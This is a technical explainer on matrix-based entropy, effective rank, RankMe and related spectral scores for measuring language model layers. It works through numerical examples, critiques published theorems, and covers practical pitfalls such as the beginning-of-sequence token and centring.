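# Matrix entropy and effective rank as measures of language model layers

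## What a layer score is and what people want from it

Matrix-based entropy and effective rank measure how many directions a set of vectors occupies and how evenly it occupies them. Both come from information theory and signal processing. Researchers now compute them on the internal vectors of each layer of a language model to describe what happens to a text as it passes through the model. The result is a single number per layer, called a layer score. Computing it requires access to the model's internals but no labelled data. Two related measures, RankMe and the participation ratio, are computed similarly but weight large and small directions differently.

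### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps one to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. In early layers, the hidden state mostly reflects the token itself. In later layers, it also carries information about the surrounding words. This is because most language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has an attention step that moves information between tokens. In autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, this information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

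A transformer layer computes an update and adds it to the hidden state it receives, so the hidden state after ten layers is the starting vector plus ten updates. This running sum is called the residual stream. If a layer adds a very large value to a hidden state, that value stays there until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

Many models also place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of the text. It has no content of its own, but its hidden state often stands out more than any other in the prompt. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that, in six models from five families, the length of this hidden state's vector jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. The layer's entropy drops at the same point, so a single token can determine the score of a whole layer.

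### The representation matrix

To score a layer, a researcher stacks its hidden states as the rows of a representation matrix. Pythia-410M, a small open model that appears often in this literature, has hidden states of 1,024 numbers, so a prompt of 20 tokens gives a matrix with 20 rows and 1,024 columns. These rows can span at most 20 independent directions, however wide the hidden states are.

Each row of the matrix can also represent a whole prompt, in which case it is the average of that prompt's token vectors. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses both versions. Prompt entropy, computed on the tokens of one prompt, measures how widely those tokens spread. Dataset entropy, computed on one averaged vector per prompt, measures how distinctly the model separates different prompts. A layer can have low prompt entropy and high dataset entropy if it maps all the tokens of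 a prompt to nearly the same vector but keeps different prompts far from each other.

### Flat clouds and round clouds

Each row of the matrix is a point in space, so the matrix is a cloud of points. Its singular values measure how far the cloud reaches along a set of perpendicular directions. The first is the direction in which the points, taken together, reach farthest from the origin, the second is the farthest-reaching direction perpendicular to the first, and so on until no spread remains. The square of each singular value is the sum of the points' squared distances from the origin along its direction.

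For example, the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) form a round cloud, and both squared singular values equal 2. If the first two points move out to (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the cloud is flat and the squared singular values are 18 and 2. As shares of the total, the squared values are 0.5 and 0.5 for the round cloud and 0.9 and 0.1 for the flat one. The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every direction with any spread at all, so it equals 2 for both clouds.

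The distances are measured from the origin, which is not always the center of the cloud. If all the points lie far from the origin in one direction, the largest singular value mostly reflects that offset rather than how the points differ. Some researchers subtract the average row first for this reason.

### Entropy as evenness, and its exponential as a count

Entropy measures how even a set of shares is, where the shares add up to one. The standard version, Shannon entropy, multiplies each share by the logarithm of its reciprocal and adds up the results. It is zero when one direction has the entire share and highest when all directions have equal shares. With natural logarithms, the round cloud has an entropy of 0.693 and the flat cloud 0.325.

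In information theory, the shares are probabilities, and entropy measures uncertainty about the outcome of an experiment. A layer score involves no experiment, and its shares are fractions of spread, which *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, calls "(pseudo-)probabilities". A layer's entropy is therefore a different quantity from the model's uncertainty about the next word, although both are called entropy and use the same formula.

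Entropy is awkward to read because it is a logarithm. Eight equal shares have an entropy of 3 bits and sixteen have 4 bits, which hides the doubling. Undoing the logarithm gives back 8 and 16. Campbell (1966), in *Exponential Entropy as a Measure of Extent of a Distribution*, justifies this step by showing that the exponential of entropy behaves like a generalised range and is exactly N for N equally likely points. When the shares are uneven, it gives the number of equal shares that would have the same entropy. This is 2 directions for the round cloud and 1.38 for the flat one. Del Giudice notes that ecologists have used the same method for decades to report an "effective number of species".

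Clouds that extend in the same number of directions can have different effective dimensions. Del Giudice draws four three-dimensional clouds of equal volume, from a sphere to a long thin ellipsoid, whose effective dimensions are 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5. The cloud with an effective dimension of 2 is a stretched ellipsoid with some extent in all three directions, and the cloud most like a disc scores 2.5. Intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many coordinates one needs to locate a point within a possibly curved cloud, is 3 for all four.

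The gap can be much wider when the space has many dimensions. Suppose one direction has 90 percent of the spread and 99 others share the remaining 10 percent equally. The exponential of the entropy is then about 2.2, although the cloud extends in a hundred directions. Campbell had already suspected that the measure might be too sensitive to sharp peaks in a distribution, and an oversized BOS vector produces such a peak.

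### Where the measures came from

The family of entropies behind these scores comes from *On Measures of Entropy and Information* (1961), in which Renyi examined what makes Shannon's formula special. One of the formula's most important properties is additivity, meaning that the entropy of two independent experiments together is the sum of their separate entropies. Renyi showed that many other formulas are also additive, including a family with an adjustable number α, called the order. Shannon's entropy is the limit of this family as α approaches 1. Higher orders give more weight to the largest shares, so a flat cloud scores lower under them.

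Engineers in signal processing sometimes need to tune the parameters of a matrix until it loses rank, for instance to locate several sources from a limited set of measurements. Standard numerical optimisation cannot do this with rank itself, which is a whole number and changes only in jumps. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli addressed this in *The Effective Rank* by replacing rank with the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, which varies smoothly. Their example is a four-by-four matrix whose entries depend on one correlation parameter. With no correlation, the rank and effective rank are both 4. At a correlation of 0.8, the rank is still 4 but the effective rank is about 1.9. They also proved that effective rank can stand for the average number of significant dimensions, in the sense of how many coefficients a good approximation needs.

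Matrix-based entropy came from statistics. Estimating the entropy of data usually requires estimating its probability distribution first, which is difficult. Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe avoided that step in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels* (2012, though later work usually dates it to its 2014 version). Their method compares every pair of data points with a similarity function, called a kernel, and puts the results in a square table, the Gram matrix. It then scales the matrix and applies a Rényi-type entropy formula to its eigenvalues. Studies of language models generally use the plain dot product as the kernel, which makes the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix equal to the squared singular values of the representation matrix. The dot product is convenient, but Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues built their theory around a narrower class of kernels, so their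 results on related quantities such as mutual information do not automatically carry over.

Researchers first used effective rank to grade neural networks, rather than to describe data, in work on image models. Developers could train these models without labels but still needed labels to find out which training run had worked best. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposed effective rank as a substitute for labels and tested it on 110 models, five training methods and 11 datasets. For a given method, models with a higher rank generally classified images better. With one method, though, the model that best recognised types of car did not have the highest rank. The paper concluded that high rank is necessary for good performance but does not guarantee it, and advised against using the score to compare models from different training methods.

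In *Diff-eRank*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied effective rank to language models and interpreted it the opposite way. They computed the effective rank of the last hidden states of a sentence's tokens in an untrained model and in its trained counterpart, and treated the decrease as a measure of what training had achieved, a kind of "noise reduction". On PIQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday physics, the decrease grew from 4.6 in the smallest OPT model to 7.3 in the largest, while accuracy rose from 62 to 77 percent.

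Garrido and colleagues treat a high rank as a good sign, while Wei and colleagues treat a large drop in rank as one. The two results are compatible because the first paper measured how different images spread apart and the second measured how the tokens of a single sentence do. Whether a higher or lower rank is better therefore depends on what it measures.

Both of these studies worked with the output end of a network. In *Does Representation Matter?*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024) computed prompt entropy at every layer of several language models, and their 2025 paper extended the work to more architectures. They reported that prompt entropy falls and later recovers across the middle layers of many autoregressive models, a pattern now called the compression valley. They also reported that middle layers often work better than the last layer for other tasks. Together, these findings make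 it tempting to use the score to choose the best layer.

### Checking a score against something else

We need measurements that do not come from the spectrum to tell whether that temptation is justified. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states without changing the model. If a probe can tell positive from negative reviews using the hidden states of layer 12, that layer contains the information in an accessible form. A failed probe is weaker evidence, since the information may be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot use.

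The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) applies the same idea on a larger scale. Its tasks test how well a single vector represents a piece of text, for example by sorting texts into categories or grouping similar ones. Skean and colleagues used 32 of these tasks in their 2024 study. For Pythia-410M, the last layer averaged 49.8 percent and the best layer 53.3 percent, so choosing the layer well can improve results. Finding the best layer this way requires labelled tasks, and a score that needs no labels would take less work.

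Interpretability researchers look for features, which are directions or patterns in hidden states that stand for something a person can name, such as text in French or a mention of a date. A single coordinate of a hidden state rarely corresponds to one such thing, so researchers train sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then judge whether the passages that activate a feature have anything recognisable in common.

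### Three different questions

People use layer scores to try to learn how compressed a layer is, how useful it is, and how interpretable its features are.

Compression is closest to what the formulas measure. The score is low when a few directions hold most of the spread, and in that sense the layer is compressed. But prompt entropy may be low because redundant tokens have merged, or only because the BOS vector is very large.

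The score is computed without reference to a task, although a layer's usefulness always depends on one. A layer has the same prompt entropy whether the user wants to detect sarcasm or sort legal documents, though a probe on that layer may do well at one and badly at the other. A wide spread also doesn't imply useful content, since the untrained models in Wei and colleagues' experiments had higher effective ranks than the trained ones.

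Interpretability is even less closely related to the spectrum. Effective rank summarises spread along perpendicular directions, but the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary need not be perpendicular and usually outnumber the coordinates of the hidden state. A feature with a clear meaning may account for very little of the spread, and the direction with the most spread may only mark the start of the prompt. A compressed layer may be useful or have features that people can easily name, but this needs to be tested for each model and set of tasks.

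## Choosing a formula: matrix entropy, effective rank, RankMe and participation ratio

Matrix-based entropy, eigenvalue effective rank, RankMe and the participation ratio all start from the singular values of a layer's representation matrix. They differ in whether they square those values before converting them to shares of their total, and in how much weight they give to the largest shares. For one layer of a small model, one formula gives a score of 1 and another gives 120, so a published score means little unless the reader knows which formula the researchers used.

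A small example shows how the formulas differ. Suppose a prompt has four tokens with the hidden states (2.83, 1.41, 0, 0), (2.83, −1.41, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), where 2.83 and 1.41 are the rounded square roots of 8 and 2. The first two vectors are long and point in similar directions. Each of the other two is short and perpendicular to the other three. The singular values of this representation matrix are 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their squares, which are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, are 16, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 22.

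### Matrix-based entropy of order α

Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives the shares p: 0.727, 0.182, 0.045 and 0.045. The matrix-based entropy of order α is then

S(α) = log(p₁^α + p₂^α + … + pₙ^α) / (1 − α)

for any positive α other than 1. The exponential of S(α) is a number of directions.

Since p^α equals p times p^(α−1), the sum inside the logarithm is an average of p^(α−1), weighted by the shares themselves. The exponential of the entropy is one divided by an average share, and the order α determines which kind of average is used. If the average share is one half, for example, the cloud has two effective directions.

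**Order 1.** The formula can't be used directly at α = 1, because both the logarithm and the denominator are zero there. As α approaches 1, their ratio approaches −Σ p log p, which is Shannon entropy. The typical share is the geometric average, 0.439 in the example, so the eigenvalue effective rank is 1/0.439 = 2.28. Physicists call the same entropy von Neumann entropy. Del Giudice found that three groups of researchers had independently derived its exponential as a measure of dimension, under the names information dimension, effective rank and effective dimensionality.

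At **order 2**, the typical share is the ordinary weighted average of the shares, with each share weighted by itself: 0.727² + 0.182² + 0.045² + 0.045² = 0.566. Its reciprocal, 1.77, is the participation ratio, which in terms of the eigenvalues is (Σλ)² / Σλ², or 22²/274.

Skean and colleagues note that this case can be computed without finding any eigenvalues. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the Gram matrix's diagonal entries, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of all its squared entries. In the example, the two long tokens each have a dot product of 10 with themselves and 6 with each other, and the two short tokens each have a dot product of 1 with themselves. The diagonal entries add up to 10 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 22 and the squared entries to 100 + 100 + 36 + 36 + 1 + 1 = 274, which gives 1.77 again.

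**Infinite order.** When α is very large, the largest share dominates the sum, and the typical share becomes the largest share. The result is the total of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, which mathematicians call the stable rank. In the example it is 22/16 = 1.38. Because the stable rank depends only on the largest share, it does not change when the remaining shares are divided differently. Del Giudice illustrates this with the eigenvalues 2, 2, 0, 0 and 2, 1, 1, 0. Both sets have a stable rank of 2, although the second has an eigenvalue effective rank of 2.83.

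At the other end of the family, as α approaches 0, every nonzero share counts equally and the result is the ordinary rank, 4. The ordinary rank is unreliable in practice because, with rounding errors, a computer rarely returns a singular value of exactly zero. Garrido and colleagues point out that one has to choose a cutoff below which a singular value counts as zero, and they prefer an entropy-based measure partly because it needs no cutoff.

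### Why higher orders give lower values

For the example, the values at orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity are 4, 2.28, 1.77 and 1.38. The values fall as the order rises whenever the nonzero shares are unequal. This is because raising the order moves the average share from the harmonic mean through the geometric and arithmetic means towards the maximum, each at least as large as the one before, and a larger average share means fewer effective directions. If all the nonzero shares are equal, every order gives the same value.

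The largest direction's share of the spread limits the participation ratio more tightly than it limits the eigenvalue effective rank. The participation ratio cannot exceed the square of the stable rank. If one direction has 90 percent of the spread, the stable rank is 1.11, so the participation ratio is at most 1.23, however many directions share the rest. The eigenvalue effective rank has no such limit and grows slowly as more directions share the remaining 10 percent.

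Small eigenvalues matter less as the order α rises, as Del Giudice also explains. Deleting the two weakest directions from the example leaves only the singular values 4 and 2. From the lowest order to the highest, the ordinary rank then falls by 50 percent, the eigenvalue effective rank by 28 percent, the participation ratio by 17 percent and the stable rank by 9 percent. Skean and colleagues say the opposite. In an appendix to their 2025 paper, they plot the entropy for eigenvalues that decline according to a power law and conclude that "for larger values of α, smaller eigenvalues contribute more to the entropy". Their 2024 paper contains the same sentence.

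The remark has little effect on their results, because they give the standard formula and typically use order 1. But it could mislead a researcher into raising α to pick up weak directions, which would produce a score that barely responds to those directions.

### RankMe and the missing square

RankMe uses the singular values themselves. Dividing 4, 2, 1 and 1 by their sum gives shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, whose Shannon entropy is 1.75 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives 3.36. RankMe is Roy and Vetterli's effective rank with a tiny constant added to each share to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

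Squaring the singular values to get the eigenvalues increases the ratio of large values to small ones. If the largest singular value is four times the smallest, the largest eigenvalue is sixteen times the smallest. The eigenvalue shares are therefore more concentrated, and the eigenvalue effective rank is lower than RankMe unless all the nonzero singular values are equal.

The table below lists the formulas, with σ for singular values and λ for eigenvalues, and compares the example with two other layers. One has the spectrum from the previous section, with 90 percent of the spread in one of 100 directions. The other has its spread divided equally among three directions.

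| Measure | Formula | Singular values 4, 2, 1, 1 | 90 percent in one of 100 directions | Three equal directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank (order 0) | number of nonzero σ | 4 | 100 | 3 |
| RankMe | exp(−Σ q log q), with q = σ/Σσ | 3.36 | 58.7 | 3 |
| Eigenvalue effective rank (order 1) | exp(−Σ p log p), with p = λ/Σλ | 2.28 | 2.19 | 3 |
| Participation ratio (order 2) | (Σλ)² / Σλ² | 1.77 | 1.23 | 3 |
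| Stable rank (infinite order) | Σλ / largest λ | 1.38 | 1.11 | 3 |

RankMe is far higher for the layer with one dominant direction than for the layer with three equal ones, while the eigenvalue effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank are all lower. No formula can convert RankMe into one of these measures, because they order the two layers differently.

The gap is just as large in real models. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) reports both measures for Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 28 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. At layer 14, where a single direction held 99.5 percent of the variance, RankMe was 120.13 and the eigenvalue effective rank of the covariance matrix was 1.06. Computing the covariance matrix requires subtracting the average hidden state, which the original RankMe does not do. This explains almost none of the gap, since RankMe was 121.24 with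 the average subtracted. At the last layer, where the leading direction held only 13 percent of the variance, RankMe was 770.63 and the effective rank was 192.90.

Wang argues that a score of 1.06 is useless for detecting damage to a model because it is already at its minimum. RankMe can still fall, but its value of 120 at layer 14 depends mostly on directions that together hold half a percent of the spread. Those directions might contain useful information or only noise, and neither formula can distinguish the two.

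Del Giudice recommends order 1 on the eigenvalues as a general-purpose measure and order 2 as a conservative estimate. He advises against infinite order because it is too insensitive. His advice is for psychological data, which rarely have one direction with 99.5 percent of the spread. For a language model, it makes sense to check the largest direction's share of the spread before choosing a formula. If that share is close to one, the eigenvalue measures mainly reflect the size of that direction, and studying the others requires using RankMe or dealing with the dominant direction first.

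### Two published statements that confuse the measures

Prompt entropy at order 1 is not equivalent to RankMe, although Skean and colleagues call it "equivalent to the RankMe measure" in their 2024 paper. In the example, the exponential of order-1 entropy is 2.28 and RankMe is 3.36. They differ because RankMe uses the singular values of the representation matrix, while order-1 entropy uses the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, which are the squares of those singular values. The two would be equivalent if one applied RankMe's formula to the Gram matrix, because a Gram matrix's singular values are the same as its eigenvalues.

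Theorem 1 in their 2025 paper instead states that effective rank is at most the exponential of order-1 entropy, and cites Roy and Vetterli for effective rank. Under Roy and Vetterli's definition, effective rank is at least that exponential, so the theorem would require 3.36 to be at most 2.28.

The mistake is in the June 2025 version of the proof. The proof scales the singular values and the eigenvalues separately, so that each set adds up to one, but then treats each scaled eigenvalue as the square of the matching scaled singular value. In the example, the largest singular value has a share of 0.5, whose square is 0.25, but the largest eigenvalue has a share of 0.727. This assumption leads to the conclusion that no eigenvalue share is larger than the matching singular-value share. Because both sets of shares add up to one, this is only possible if they are identical.

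The last step of the proof uses majorization, a way of comparing how concentrated two lists are, and it works once the direction is right. Majorization compares the running totals of the two lists, each sorted from largest to smallest. These totals are 0.727, 0.909, 0.955 and 1 for the eigenvalue shares, and 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1 for the singular-value shares. The list with the higher running totals is more concentrated and has the lower entropy. Squaring always concentrates the shares in this way, so the eigenvalue effective rank is never higher than RankMe.

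The Rényi family gives a second way to check this. The order-2 value for the singular-value shares is (Σσ)² / Σσ² = 64/22 = 2.91, and the order-½ value for the eigenvalue shares is the same expression. Rényi values never increase with order, so RankMe, the order-1 value for the singular-value shares, must be at least 2.91, and the eigenvalue effective rank, the order-1 value for the eigenvalue shares, must be at most 2.91. The same reasoning works for any matrix.

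Theorem 1 is true, though less informative, if effective rank is computed from the covariance matrix of the hidden states instead of from the hidden states themselves. Wei and colleagues apply Roy and Vetterli's formula this way, and they note that when the covariance matrix's eigenvalues add up to one, effective rank equals the exponential of matrix entropy. The theorem's inequality then becomes an equality.

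The two readings are easy to confuse because Roy and Vetterli define effective rank for any matrix, but their examples include covariance matrices and others with no negative eigenvalues, for which singular values and eigenvalues are the same. Del Giudice cites them for a measure he computes from the eigenvalues of covariance and correlation matrices. A paper that reports an "effective rank" therefore needs to specify which matrix went into the formula.

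If Skean and colleagues computed the entropy curves in their two papers from the eigenvalue formula they print, neither error affects the curves, but the errors do affect their interpretation. Skean and colleagues take Theorem 1 to mean that "a large effective rank implies a high entropy", and the table contains a counterexample, with a RankMe of 58.7 and an eigenvalue effective rank of 2.19. The correct inequality supports only the reverse, that high entropy implies a high RankMe. Evidence that RankMe predicts the accuracy of image models also doesn't automatically extend to matrix-based entropy, because Garrido and colleagues tested the version that doesn't square the singular values.

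### The dot product and the Gaussian kernel

The dot product used so far is also called the linear kernel. The original definition of matrix-based entropy, repeated in *Robust and Fast Measure of Information via Low-rank Representation* (2022), requires the kernel to be infinitely divisible. This means that raising every entry of the Gram matrix to any positive power gives another valid Gram matrix, one with no negative eigenvalues. Sanchez Giraldo and Principe (2013), in *Information Theoretic Learning with Infinitely Divisible Kernels*, arrived at this condition by starting from Renyi's axioms for entropy and working out what properties a matrix version would have.

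The most common kernel of this type is the Gaussian kernel. It measures the similarity of two points x and y as exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2w²), where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them and w is a width chosen by the researcher. Identical points have a similarity of 1, and points many widths apart have a similarity close to 0. Raising this expression to a power only changes the width, so the result is still a Gaussian kernel.

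The linear kernel is not infinitely divisible, although Skean and colleagues include it in their list of kernels that are. Dot products can be negative, and a negative number has no real square root. The condition can fail even when no dot product is negative. For example, three vectors of length 1 at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees have dot products of 0.71, 0.71 and 0 with one another. Taking the square root of every entry in their Gram matrix gives a matrix with an eigenvalue of −0.19. Prompt entropy can still be computed, because it depends only on the eigenvalues of the original Gram matrix, which are never negative.

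They chose the linear kernel because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent concepts such as truthfulness or parts of speech in ways that a flat boundary can separate. The linear kernel also makes the result easy to interpret, because each eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, which is not the case with a Gaussian kernel.

Del Giudice cautions that measures based on a covariance matrix capture only the linear part of the relationships in the data. For instance, points spread evenly around a circle have an eigenvalue effective rank of 2, although a single angle locates each of them. A Gaussian kernel, which compares nearby points, can respond to such curved structure, but its score depends heavily on the width. A very narrow kernel treats every token as unique, and widening it makes the tokens count as more alike until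 they are nearly identical. For the four tokens in the example, the exponential of order-1 entropy falls from 4.00 with a width of 0.5 to 3.12 with a width of 2 and 1.19 with a width of 10.

The two kernels also treat long vectors differently. Every diagonal entry of a Gaussian Gram matrix is 1, so each token contributes equally to their sum. With the dot product, a token contributes its squared length. The two long tokens in the example account for 20 of the total of 22, and in a real prompt an oversized BOS token can account for nearly all of it. Scaling each token to the same length removes this imbalance, but it changes what the score measures.

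### Two relatives: LiDAR and α-ReQ

Two other scores in this literature also use eigenvalues but ask a different question of them or summarise them differently.

LiDAR, which Thilak and colleagues introduced for image models in 2024, needs several altered copies of each input and treats the copies of one input as a class. It applies linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions in which classes differ a lot from one another but vary little internally, and computes an effective rank from the resulting eigenvalues. In their 2024 study of language models, Skean and colleagues made 16 copies of each prompt by splitting words, changing characters at random and imitating typing errors, then averaged the token vectors of each copy.

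LiDAR uses the altered copies of each prompt to discount directions along which those copies differ, whereas dataset entropy counts these directions like any others. For example, a layer might separate prompts mainly by how many typing errors they contain. LiDAR would discount that direction because copies of the same prompt also differ in their typing errors. LiDAR requires running the model 16 times for each prompt, and its result depends on which alterations the researcher thinks should not matter.

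α-ReQ, which Agrawal and colleagues proposed in 2022, describes how quickly the eigenvalues decline. It assumes that they follow a power law, in which the eigenvalue in position i is proportional to i^(−α), and the score is the estimated α. This α has nothing to do with the order of a Rényi entropy. A value of 0 means that all directions are equal, and higher values mean a steeper decline, so α-ReQ usually rises when effective rank falls. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the example's eigenvalues and their positions gives about 2.16.

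Four eigenvalues are too few to tell whether a power law fits well, and the fit can be doubtful for larger matrices too. If the eigenvalues drop abruptly to zero after some position, no single exponent describes them. Garrido and colleagues similarly argue that α-ReQ relies on strong assumptions that fail when representations collapse into fewer dimensions, and that it agrees with RankMe only where those assumptions hold. In their experiments with image models, RankMe was better on average for choosing training settings. An entropy-based score does not assume any particular shape for the spectrum, but it does not describe that shape either.

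### Changes that leave the scores the same

With the dot product as the kernel, multiplying every hidden state by the same number doesn't change any of the measures in the table. Doubling the example's hidden states changes the singular values to 8, 4, 2 and 2, but the shares stay the same. Hidden states can grow from layer to layer without affecting the score if they grow equally in all directions. With a fixed-width Gaussian kernel, such growth can change the score. For a width of 2, multiplying the hidden states by 4 has the same effect as reducing the width to 0.5, and the score rises from 3.12 to 4.00.

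Rotating the whole cloud also leaves the scores unchanged. A rotation can change every coordinate of every hidden state, but it preserves the lengths of the states and the angles between them, so the Gram matrix stays the same. Roy and Vetterli proved both properties for their effective rank. The scores therefore don't show which directions a layer uses or what those directions represent, which matters when researchers try to link a score to particular features. Two layers could have identical spectra and use entirely different directions.

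The score also doesn't depend on the order of the rows. Shuffling the hidden states after the model has computed them leaves it unchanged, although shuffling the words of the prompt would normally change the hidden states themselves. Skean and colleagues also use a measure that does depend on order, called curvature, which is the average angle between consecutive steps from one token's hidden state to the next.

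Stretching a single direction changes the scores. Doubling the strongest direction in the example makes the singular values 8, 2, 1 and 1, which lowers RankMe from 3.36 to 2.67 and the eigenvalue effective rank from 2.28 to 1.44. Doubling one of the weakest directions instead makes the singular values 4, 2, 2 and 1, which raises the two scores to 3.57 and 2.72. In both cases the four tokens are still linearly independent and a linear probe could compensate for the stretch by adjusting its weights, so the scores can change a great deal while the information available to a probe stays the same.

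Sums of matrices are less predictable, and each layer of a transformer produces one by adding its update to the residual stream. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank of a sum is at most the sum of the two effective ranks if both matrices are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues. They left open whether this holds for other matrices, but it does not hold in general. For example, a diagonal matrix with one entry of 1,000 and eight entries of 1 has a RankMe of 1.06. A matrix whose only nonzero entry is −1,000, in the same position as the 1,000, has a RankMe of 1. Their sum has eight equal nonzero singular values and a RankMe of 8.

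A layer can do the same thing by cancelling one very large component of the residual stream. The ordinary rank falls only from 9 to 8, while RankMe increases more than sevenfold. A sharp rise in the score from one layer to the next may therefore mean that the layer removed a dominant direction without adding any new ones.

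## Computing the score for one layer

Before applying any of these formulas, a researcher has to choose which texts to use, which hidden states become rows of the representation matrix, and whether to shift or rescale those rows. These choices can change the score more than which formula is used. In one small model, rescaling the rows raised the eigenvalue effective rank of a middle layer from 1 to 309.

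In the pseudocode below, Z is the representation matrix.

```
score(Z, normalise, centre):
    convert Z to 64-bit numbers
    if normalise: divide every row by its length
    if centre:    subtract the average row from every row
    N, D = number of rows, number of columns
    M = Z Zᵀ if N ≤ D, otherwise Zᵀ Z
    λ = eigenvalues of M, with any below zero set to zero
    p = λ / sum(λ)
    q = √λ / sum(√λ)
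    entropy = −sum(p log p)          (0 log 0 counts as 0)
    ceiling = min(N, D), or min(N − 1, D) if centred
    return entropy, exp(entropy), exp(−sum(q log q)),
           1 / sum(p²), largest p, ceiling
```

The output is the order-1 matrix-based entropy, the eigenvalue effective rank, RankMe, the participation ratio, the largest direction's share, and the highest value that any of the three counts can reach. The four-token example from the previous section is a convenient test of an implementation:

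| Treatment of the rows | Eigenvalue effective rank | RankMe | Participation ratio | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28 | 3.36 | 1.77 | 4 |
| Centred | 2.33 | 2.76 | 2.04 | 3 |
| Normalised | 3.63 | 3.89 | 3.39 | 4 |
| Normalised, then centred | 2.73 | 2.92 | 2.56 | 3 |

### Choosing texts and rows

Skean and colleagues took most of their prompts from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and left out section headings and anything shorter than 30 tokens. Wang used 256 passages from a collection of instructions and answers, and kept them the same so that any change in the score had to come from the model.

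The type of text affects the result. In 2024, Skean and colleagues measured prompt entropy on prompts from a medical chatbot and found that the values in the middle layers of transformers fell into two separate groups. Neither prompt length nor overlap with the training data explained the split. An average over such prompts falls between the groups and is typical of neither, so plotting the distribution before averaging is worthwhile.

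Prompt entropy gives one score per prompt, which the researcher averages over many prompts, while dataset entropy gives one score for the whole collection. A third option is to pool the tokens of all the prompts in one matrix, as Wang did with about 31,000 tokens. A pooled score mixes the spread of tokens within prompts with the spread between prompts. Pooling also requires care with padding, the filler that brings short passages up to a common length. Wang excluded the padding, which filled more than half of the 65,536 token positions.

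Theorem 2 in Skean and colleagues' 2025 paper links higher prompt entropy to higher dataset entropy, but one of its estimates can exceed the highest possible entropy. For N prompts and hidden states of D numbers, the theorem gives an order-2 dataset entropy near log(D²/N) when every prompt has maximal entropy, and near log(D²/N³) when every prompt has minimal entropy. With 100 prompts and 1,024 numbers per hidden state, the first estimate is 9.3, about twice the maximum for 100 rows, log 100 = 4.6.

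The proof leaves out the step that scales the eigenvalues to add up to one. With that step restored, the theorem's assumptions give a dataset entropy of about 4.5 in both cases. The prompt averages point in random directions in both, and only their lengths differ. Multiplying all rows by the same number does not change the score. The theorem therefore gives no reason to use one entropy as a stand-in for the other.

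Measurements on real models also suggest that the choice of rows matters. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) computed the participation ratio of a Llama 3 model, using the hidden state of each sentence's last token as a row. The participation ratio peaked in the middle layers, where Skean and colleagues found that Pythia's prompt entropy dipped. The two studies used different models and formulas, so the choice of rows may not explain the whole difference.

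### Deciding what to do with the first token

One oversized token vector can greatly distort the score. Suppose a prompt has a BOS vector of length 1,000 and 99 other token vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. The eigenvalue effective rank is then 1.0015 and RankMe is 2.05. Without the BOS row, both are 99.

To check for this problem, one can divide each row's squared length by the sum of all the squared lengths. The largest direction's share of the spread is at least the largest of these fractions. The check also works for models without a BOS token, where the first ordinary token may be the oversized one.

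The simplest remedy is to run the model with the BOS token and delete its row afterwards. Leaving the token out of the input would change the hidden states of later tokens, which draw information from it. Centring doesn't solve the problem, because when one of N rows is far longer than the rest, subtracting the average row removes only about 1/N of the matrix's total squared length, or 1 percent for a prompt of 100 tokens.

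The BOS token also distorts dataset entropy, though less obviously. In an autoregressive model, its hidden state is the same in every prompt because it receives no information from later tokens. A BOS vector of length 1,000 adds a vector of length 10 to the average of a 100-token prompt, and a vector of length 20 in the same direction to the average of a 50-token prompt. Centring removes this contribution if all the prompts are equally long. Otherwise, the strongest direction in the matrix may reflect little more than prompt length. Leaving the BOS token out of the average avoids this problem.

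### Centring

Centring removes the offset that all the rows share, so the score measures only how they differ. Skean and colleagues' formula, like the original RankMe, omits this step.

In the four-token example, centring raises the eigenvalue effective rank slightly but lowers RankMe from 3.36 to 2.76. Centring shrinks the strongest direction, which makes the eigenvalue shares more even, but it also removes one dimension. Losing that dimension affects RankMe more because RankMe gives weak dimensions more weight.

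Real hidden states can have a large common offset. Wang found that centring raised RankMe from 771 to 823 at the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B. The effect on eigenvalue measures can be much bigger. After further training of the same model, the average cosine similarity between tokens at that layer was 0.39, so about 39 percent of the normalised tokens' total squared length lay along the direction of their average. The centred effective rank was 175. Without centring, the entropy could be at most 0.67 (from the split between the average direction and the rest) plus 61 percent of log 175, which gives an effective rank of no more than 45.

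Wang also found that in one type of failed training, RankMe computed with centring fell in all three runs, but without centring it rose in two of them. Researchers rarely report whether they centred the matrix.

Averaging tokens makes the offset more important, since the differences between tokens partly cancel while the offset stays. Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built their rows this way in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, to choose layers whose hidden states could help a small draft model predict the main model's next tokens. They kept the 30 percent of positions where the main model's next-token predictions were least certain, divided them into blocks of 32, and averaged across blocks and 200 samples to get 32 rows per layer.

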